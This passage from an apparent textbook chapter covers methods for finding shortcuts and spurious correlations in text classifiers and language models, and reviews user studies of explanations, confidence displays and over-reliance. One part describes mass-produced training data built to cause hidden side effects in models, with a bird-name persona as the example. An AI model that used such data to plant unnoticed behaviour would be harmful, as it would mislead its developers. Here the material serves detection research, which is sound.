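Finally, they used the neighbours' majority vote as the prediction whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. On ANLI, a collection that people wrote to fool such models, this raised accuracy from 47.2% to 48.5% for BERT and from 44.4% to 47.9% for RoBERTa. On ordinary SNLI pairs it made almost no difference. It also did not remove the overlap shortcut. When the sentences overlapped completely but the second did not follow from the first, BERT's accuracy rose only from 23.3% to 25.4%. Neighbours found with the model's own representations tend to repeat its mistake. For example, at least eight of the festival review's ten neighbours would vote "positive".

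### Highlighting words in the training examples

In the constructed case, the developer noticed the word that the neighbours had in common. This is much harder when the reviews are long. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues therefore highlighted the words that made each training example influential (*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, 2021). One version of their method uses the gradient of the influence score with respect to the example's words. Another trains a simple classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential, then lists the words the classifier relies on.

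They tried this on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that sometimes include a rating such as "8/10". Their BERT model relied on these ratings, since subtracting each rating from 10 changed 34% of its predictions on 100 test reviews. Ordinary highlighting of the test review put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words in up to 78% of cases. The best combination of influential examples and highlighting did so in 99% of cases, but the worst did so in only 48%.

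The method also helped with yes-or-no questions about a passage. When the model got a question wrong, the most influential training examples often had the same form as the question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing "the same as" to "different from" should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23%.

In a small user study, nine graduate students looked for words that the researchers had planted in film reviews. They identified 3.7% of the planted words from influential examples alone, 31.6% from highlighted test reviews and 47.0% from the combination. With influential examples alone, most gave up early. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies the same idea to images and uses it to find a planted red patch.

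These methods work best when the test set contains the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on planted signals, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. None of the three kinds of explanation they tested, including influential training examples, reliably revealed a signal that the user did not know about. They advise computing influence for an input that contains the suspected signal. The festival investigation started with such an input only because the developer had picked a misclassified review.

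### Data maps

A data map plots the training examples by how the model's confidence in them developed during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to the correct label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ after each of E epochs (passes through the training data). The vertical axis is the mean of these probabilities and the horizontal axis is their standard deviation:

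$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i\mid x_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i\mid x_i)-\mu_i\big)^2}$$

They call the mean "confidence" and the standard deviation "variability". The map has three main regions, shown here with invented probabilities for four epochs:

| Region | Probabilities | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
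| Ambiguous | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Hard to learn | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Both axes are measured quantities, so the plot has none of the distortion that a t-SNE projection causes. Two dots at the same height have the same average confidence. But neighbouring dots may be completely different texts, because the map doesn't measure how similar texts are. The positions also depend on the training run. On one dataset, the values from five random seeds had average correlations of at least 0.75.

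Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn examples often have wrong labels. On SNLI, they trained a simple classifier to flag examples with suspiciously low confidence, then checked a sample by hand. Of the flagged examples, 76% were mislabelled or ambiguous even to people, compared with 4% of the others.

Ambiguous examples were the most useful for training. On WinoGrande, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences, RoBERTa was 78.7% accurate when trained on only the most ambiguous third of the data, compared with 79.7% for all the data and 73.3% for a random third. On a related test from another source, the model trained on the ambiguous third did better than the one trained on everything (87.6% compared with 86.0%). But with only the most ambiguous 17%, the model learned nothing until some of those examples were replaced with easy ones.

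A data map could hide the festival shortcut. The 95 positive reviews containing "festival" would probably be easy to learn, so nobody would inspect them. The five negative ones would be hard to learn and look like labelling errors. If a developer deleted them without reading them, every remaining review with the word would be positive, and the shortcut would always give the right label for those reviews. The neighbour test for wrong labels could flag the same five reviews.

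### Tracing shortcuts in language models

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar investigation of Tülu 3, a chatbot whose fine-tuning data are public. The chatbot often wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal words. To find the source, a language model first described every training prompt and response in short phrases. A program then retrieved the 1,000 response phrases most similar to "provides extensive code examples" and counted what the matching prompts had in common. Formal vocabulary came up 831 times. The word "elucidate" occurred about 2,000 times in the data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

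This search uses a separate embedding model, so it can only suggest a cause. For other behaviours, Murray and colleagues also tested the cause by changing the input or the data. Adding LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, to mathematics problems made Tülu 3 use a Python library 50% more often. The model's accuracy fell because it couldn't run the code and invented the results.

They also found about 250 training examples that correctly reject questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model had learned to reject questions about real inventions too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions, made it reject true claims less often. It still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

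Similar behaviour occurs in models whose training data are not public. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Outsiders can test which wordings trigger this reply but can't trace it to training examples.

Companies can trace a model's odd patterns through their own data pipelines. *No Second Run* (2026) describes AI agents that detect such patterns in replies to greetings and common questions, then trace them through six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages. People decide what to investigate first and approve the fixes.

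Even the right training examples may not make the cause obvious. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause unexpected behaviour. In an earlier example, training on a list of outdated bird names made a model adopt a 19th-century persona. A person reading ten entries from that list would see only bird names. In the 2026 study, the best language models predicted the side effects better than people did, so a developer might ask one to read the examples as well.

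### When the methods disagree

| Disagreement | Possible reason | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours share a word, but deleting it changes nothing | They share a topic, or another word has the same effect | Delete the related words together |
| Deleting the word changes the score, but the neighbours don't share it | Other similarities outweigh the word | Compare the neighbours of the original and the edited text |
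| The neighbours share the word, but the map shows no group | The two coordinates omit the difference | Find a direction on some texts and plot others along it |
| Influence scores and neighbours give different examples | They measure different things | Retrain without each set, and without random examples |
| Deleting the word lowers the score, but retraining on balanced data doesn't help | The model learned the association earlier, or the new data are still unbalanced in another way | Test the model from before fine-tuning, and search for related words |

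Tests that change something should count for more as evidence about causes than tests that only describe the data or the model. Editing the input tests what the trained model relies on, and retraining tests where it learned to rely on it.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows how often correlations in the data disagree with the results of edits. A language model proposed cues that could serve as shortcuts for judging sentence pairs, and statistical tests narrowed them down to ten. Another language model then edited each cue out of a sample of pairs while trying to keep the correct label the same. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10. The festival shortcut's odds ratio of 23 would therefore not have been enough to show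 that the model relied on it.

Edits can give misleading results too. In a check of 100 edited pairs, 94 still had the correct label. An edit may also change more than the intended cue, and the program removed all the cues at once when several occurred together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit for each cue.

Highlighted words and influential examples can also conflict. Han and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on sentiment but not on sentence pairs. They suggest that single words explain little when the answer depends on how two sentences relate, so highlighting is less suitable there.

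A developer should choose the methods before seeing the results and report the results from every one. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could otherwise pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets out a suitable format for reports on a language model's behaviour. The report starts with the behaviour and how often it occurs, then lists each supported cause with the edit that demonstrated it, followed by the rejected causes with the edits that had no effect. For the festival review, the report would include the failed attempt to change the prediction with "preview".

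## How people use examples, maps and confidence scores

The developer in the festival investigation treated every display as a hint and then tested it. Most people who see an explanation can't retrain the model or edit its data. They just decide whether to accept the answer. Only experiments with people can show whether the explanation helps them.

### Decisions, predictions and trust

Some of these experiments measure whether people make better decisions, such as labeling more reviews correctly. Others test whether people understand the model by asking them to predict what it will do with another text. A third group measures trust, either with a questionnaire or by counting how often people accept the model's answer.

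More trust can make decisions worse. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly and a person has the final say. These invented numbers show what an explanation might change:

| What the person sees | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 72 + 14 = 86 |
| Label and explanation | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 + 8 = 84 |

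With the explanation, the person accepts 88 labels instead of 78 but makes two more mistakes. Accepting wrong output is called over-reliance. If the classifier had been right on 95 of the reviews, the same change in behaviour would have raised the number of correct decisions from 89 to about 92. An experiment with a very accurate model can therefore make almost any persuasive display look useful.

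### Training examples in a quiz game

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested training examples, highlighted words and guesses with scores in one experiment. The task was Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first, and a player can interrupt to answer. Players gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one, so they have to weigh speed against certainty. Each player had a computer teammate that updated its suggestions every four words, but the player decided when to answer and what to say.

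The computer searched for the Wikipedia page or old quiz question that best matched the words so far, and gave the answer attached to it. Players could see up to three kinds of help:

- the computer's ten best guesses, with scores
- snippets of the best-matching documents, which served as the training examples
- highlights on the words that the question shared with those documents

This gave eight combinations, including no help. The program varied them at random from question to question, so the researchers could compare each player's results with and without each kind of help.

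The training examples were guaranteed to be faithful because the system took its answer from the documents it retrieved. Influence scores for a neural network don't have that guarantee. The scores next to the guesses measured only how well the documents matched the question and were not probabilities. In one case, "Congo River" scored 0.199 and "Zambezi" 0.112, and the gap was more informative than either number. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about calibrated confidence scores.

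Feng and Boyd-Graber used 160 questions that were new to the Quizbowl community and recruited 40 enthusiasts and 40 crowd workers. After removing players who had answered very few questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. They then used a regression to separate the effect of the displays from each player's skill and each question's difficulty.

Training examples helped novices most, and highlights helped experts most. Experts, but not novices, gained extra from seeing both, probably because the highlights then marked the shared words in both texts. For novices, training examples and scored guesses together helped less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because they had too much to read in the time available.

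The help also led novices to answer too early. Without it they waited much longer than experts, but with it they answered at about the same point despite being less accurate. They got more questions right early on but also accepted more bad guesses. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts ignored its poor suggestions. The regression can't fully show this harm because it adjusts for when the player answered, so a display that leads people to answer too soon could still look helpful.

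People can reject a correct guess even when they see a faithful training example. On a question about Copernicus, the computer guessed correctly, and the training example mentioned the same preface to his book as the question did, but it also contained a confusing "not". Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers. But on a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the training examples answered correctly before the halfway point. Without the examples, the earliest correct answer came after 72% of the question.

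The difference between experts and novices may not be due to skill alone, because the experts competed against each other and the novices played without opponents. The study also didn't track which parts of the screen players looked at.

### Similar reviews and random highlights

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by other crowd workers. A simple linear classifier got 87% of the test reviews right. Each display was shown to a separate group of 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. The display with training examples showed the genuine review and the fake review most similar to the one being judged.

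| What people saw with the review | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two training reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

When people did not see the classifier's label, the two training reviews gave no statistically significant improvement over guessing. When they did see it, the reviews raised accuracy by almost eight percentage points, but this doesn't show that people learned anything from the reviews. The classifier was so much better than the participants that anyone who always followed its label would have been more accurate than every group. People who saw the training reviews followed the label more often, but they did not follow right labels significantly more often than wrong ones.

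Highlighting random words also made people follow the label more often than showing the label alone. They followed it 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. So the real highlights carried some information, but part of their effect came from showing people something that looked like a reason.

Lai and Tan also gave some groups false figures for the classifier's accuracy. People followed the label more when told the classifier was 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, than when given no figure. Adding that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times" removed the effect. People seem to have taken any percentage as a sign of quality, and to have understood it only when they saw it as a count.

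### Does an explanation add anything to a confidence score?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the model alone had done better than the people it was helping in every comparable study they reviewed, including the one on hotel reviews. They therefore chose tasks that people and models did about equally well: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Of the 1,626 participants, everyone who had help saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw explanations.

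On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's label and confidence score reached 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. No group saw the label without the confidence score, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from the score.

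For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented example above. But for book reviews, highlights raised people's accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. The model's mistakes there were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to be suspicious of it.

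Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting words that supported the model's second choice of label whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended. This could only help if they could work out the right answer themselves, and they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

These results cover highlighted words and written reasons. The researchers left out training examples because readers would have to work out how each example relates to the text. That objection is reasonable, but they did not test it, and the novices in the quiz game did benefit from training examples.

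### Can people predict what the model will do?

Hase and Bansal (2020; a different Bansal), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested understanding more directly. They trained 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of classifiers for film reviews and for predicting income from a table of personal data. In one test, students studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output on new ones. In the other, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted whether an edit to the input would change the output. Students took each test first without explanations and then with them.

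The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so students couldn't succeed just by judging the reviews themselves. They compared five kinds of explanation. One came from a prototype model, which compares each input with a small set of learned cases and gives it the label of the closest one. Students saw that closest case, so the example was part of how the model decided, as in the quiz game.

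Prototypes raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 percentage points, from a baseline of about 63%, with a margin of error of 8.6 points. On new inputs, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, with a margin of 9.6. Both figures combine film reviews with the income data. For film reviews alone, the gain over both tests was 3.7 points, with a margin of 9.7, so it may be zero. The study reports 20 such comparisons, and on average one in 20 looks significant by chance. The result is therefore promising but weak evidence for examples that a model actually uses.

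Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next question right. A display that combined four methods was among the highest rated, but it brought no clear improvement. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that on beer reviews, 70% of participants considered the model's help useful when it came with highlights chosen by a person, compared with 57% when they saw only the confidence, but the highlights did not significantly improve their decisions.

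### How people judge a language model's confidence

Chatbots usually show no confidence score, so people have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to do this for answers from three older models. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

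Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging whether they were correct. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People also trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure". To simulate a chatbot whose wording accurately reflects its uncertainty, the researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's probability. This brought people's confidence closer to the models' real accuracy.

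It did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) varied how much detail people saw about a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. People could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded by their token probabilities.

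| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Shading words made people significantly more likely to agree with answers overall, but the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the extra trust did not help them. People may have agreed more because shading a few words makes all the others look certain.

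Seeing a score for each step led people to check outside sources less before answering. They opened a link on about 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the display itself. This works only if the scores are reliable, but they came from the same model as the answers, and a model can be confident when it is wrong.

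The study can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences. The shading used token probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages that the model generated as text. The three displays also differed in visual design. The researchers argue that such displays differ in these ways in practice too.

### The thin evidence on maps

The evaluations of SemLa and EBBE-Text, the two map tools described earlier, mostly tested whether people liked the tools and could read them. Neither evaluation compared people with and without the map, so neither can show that a map improves decisions or predictions, or even increases trust.

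Six specialists in language processing evaluated SemLa, three in the first round and five in the second, with two in both. They tried the tool on set tasks, discussed it in interviews and rated statements about it. In the second round, all five agreed that it was useful, and four praised the map in particular. One of the six had advised on the design from the beginning, and three others were that person's teammates. Battogtokh and colleagues did not measure how many model errors the specialists found or how many false patterns they believed. The specialists' comments are still useful for design. They disagreed about which view was the most valuable, and two wanted the tool to guide users through common tasks.

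Delaforge and colleagues asked seven researchers to rate EBBE-Text from 1 to 7. It scored 6.1 for saving time but only 5.1 for conveying the big picture, which people usually want from a map. The tool was designed mainly to explain small neighbourhoods. Delaforge and colleagues also tested 21 master's students on reading the displays, using 23 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

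Students correctly answered 85% of the questions about the view with the decision boundary and 64% of those about the ordinary PCA, t-SNE and UMAP maps. Only two questions covered those maps, and the researchers note that judging closeness is partly subjective. Even a student who correctly reads two dots as far apart may draw a false conclusion about the model because of the distortions described earlier.

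Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Tok, which found that showing uncertainty as distances in the representation space can improve people's performance on a task. This is some evidence for using distance to show uncertainty, but not for maps in general.

### Designing a display

People need some knowledge of the subject to use an explanation well. Quiz experts could tell a relevant document from a misleading one, so training examples with the shared words highlighted suit specialists. But designers shouldn't rely on people's own view of their expertise, because in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the model's answers on it. A low confidence score should give people without specialist knowledge something they can do, such as opening a source or passing the question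 to someone else.

**How many items to show.** None of these experiments compared different numbers of training examples. Participants saw one prototype, two reviews or a few snippets, and novices did worse than expected when the snippets came with a list of guesses. One or two examples per label, with more on request, is a sensible starting point, but it is a guess. There is better evidence for highlighting the words that matter in each example. In the study of planted words described earlier, graduate students found far more of the planted words when the influential examples came with highlights.

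Showing people a model's overall accuracy can raise their trust even when the accuracy is low, so a warning such as "wrong about 3 times in 10 on reviews like this" is safer than "70% accurate". For language models, Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but…" was less effective. A map could have a caption saying that the gaps between groups may not be real, although none of these studies tested one. Links to sources should stay easy to see next to any detailed uncertainty display, since people may otherwise stop checking.

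Designers can also start from what readers doubt. In the study behind *U-Lens* (2026), participants read long chatbot answers, highlighted passages that seemed uncertain, and said what they might do next and what information would help. Shading text by the model's confidence doesn't help a reader who doubts a passage with a high confidence score.

A test of an explanation display should include outputs known to be wrong and count separately how often people accept right and wrong ones, because average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Ratings are a poor substitute for either measure. One group should see a meaningless version of the explanation, such as random training examples or a map with shuffled dots. If people accept the model's answers just as often with the meaningless version, the real one is persuading them by its appearance.

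The test also has to be large enough. If each group has 48 people who each judge four wrong answers, there are 192 judgements per group. When people accept about half of the wrong answers, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about five percentage points, even if every judgement is independent. A test of this size could easily miss the effect of a display that raised that acceptance rate by six percentage points.
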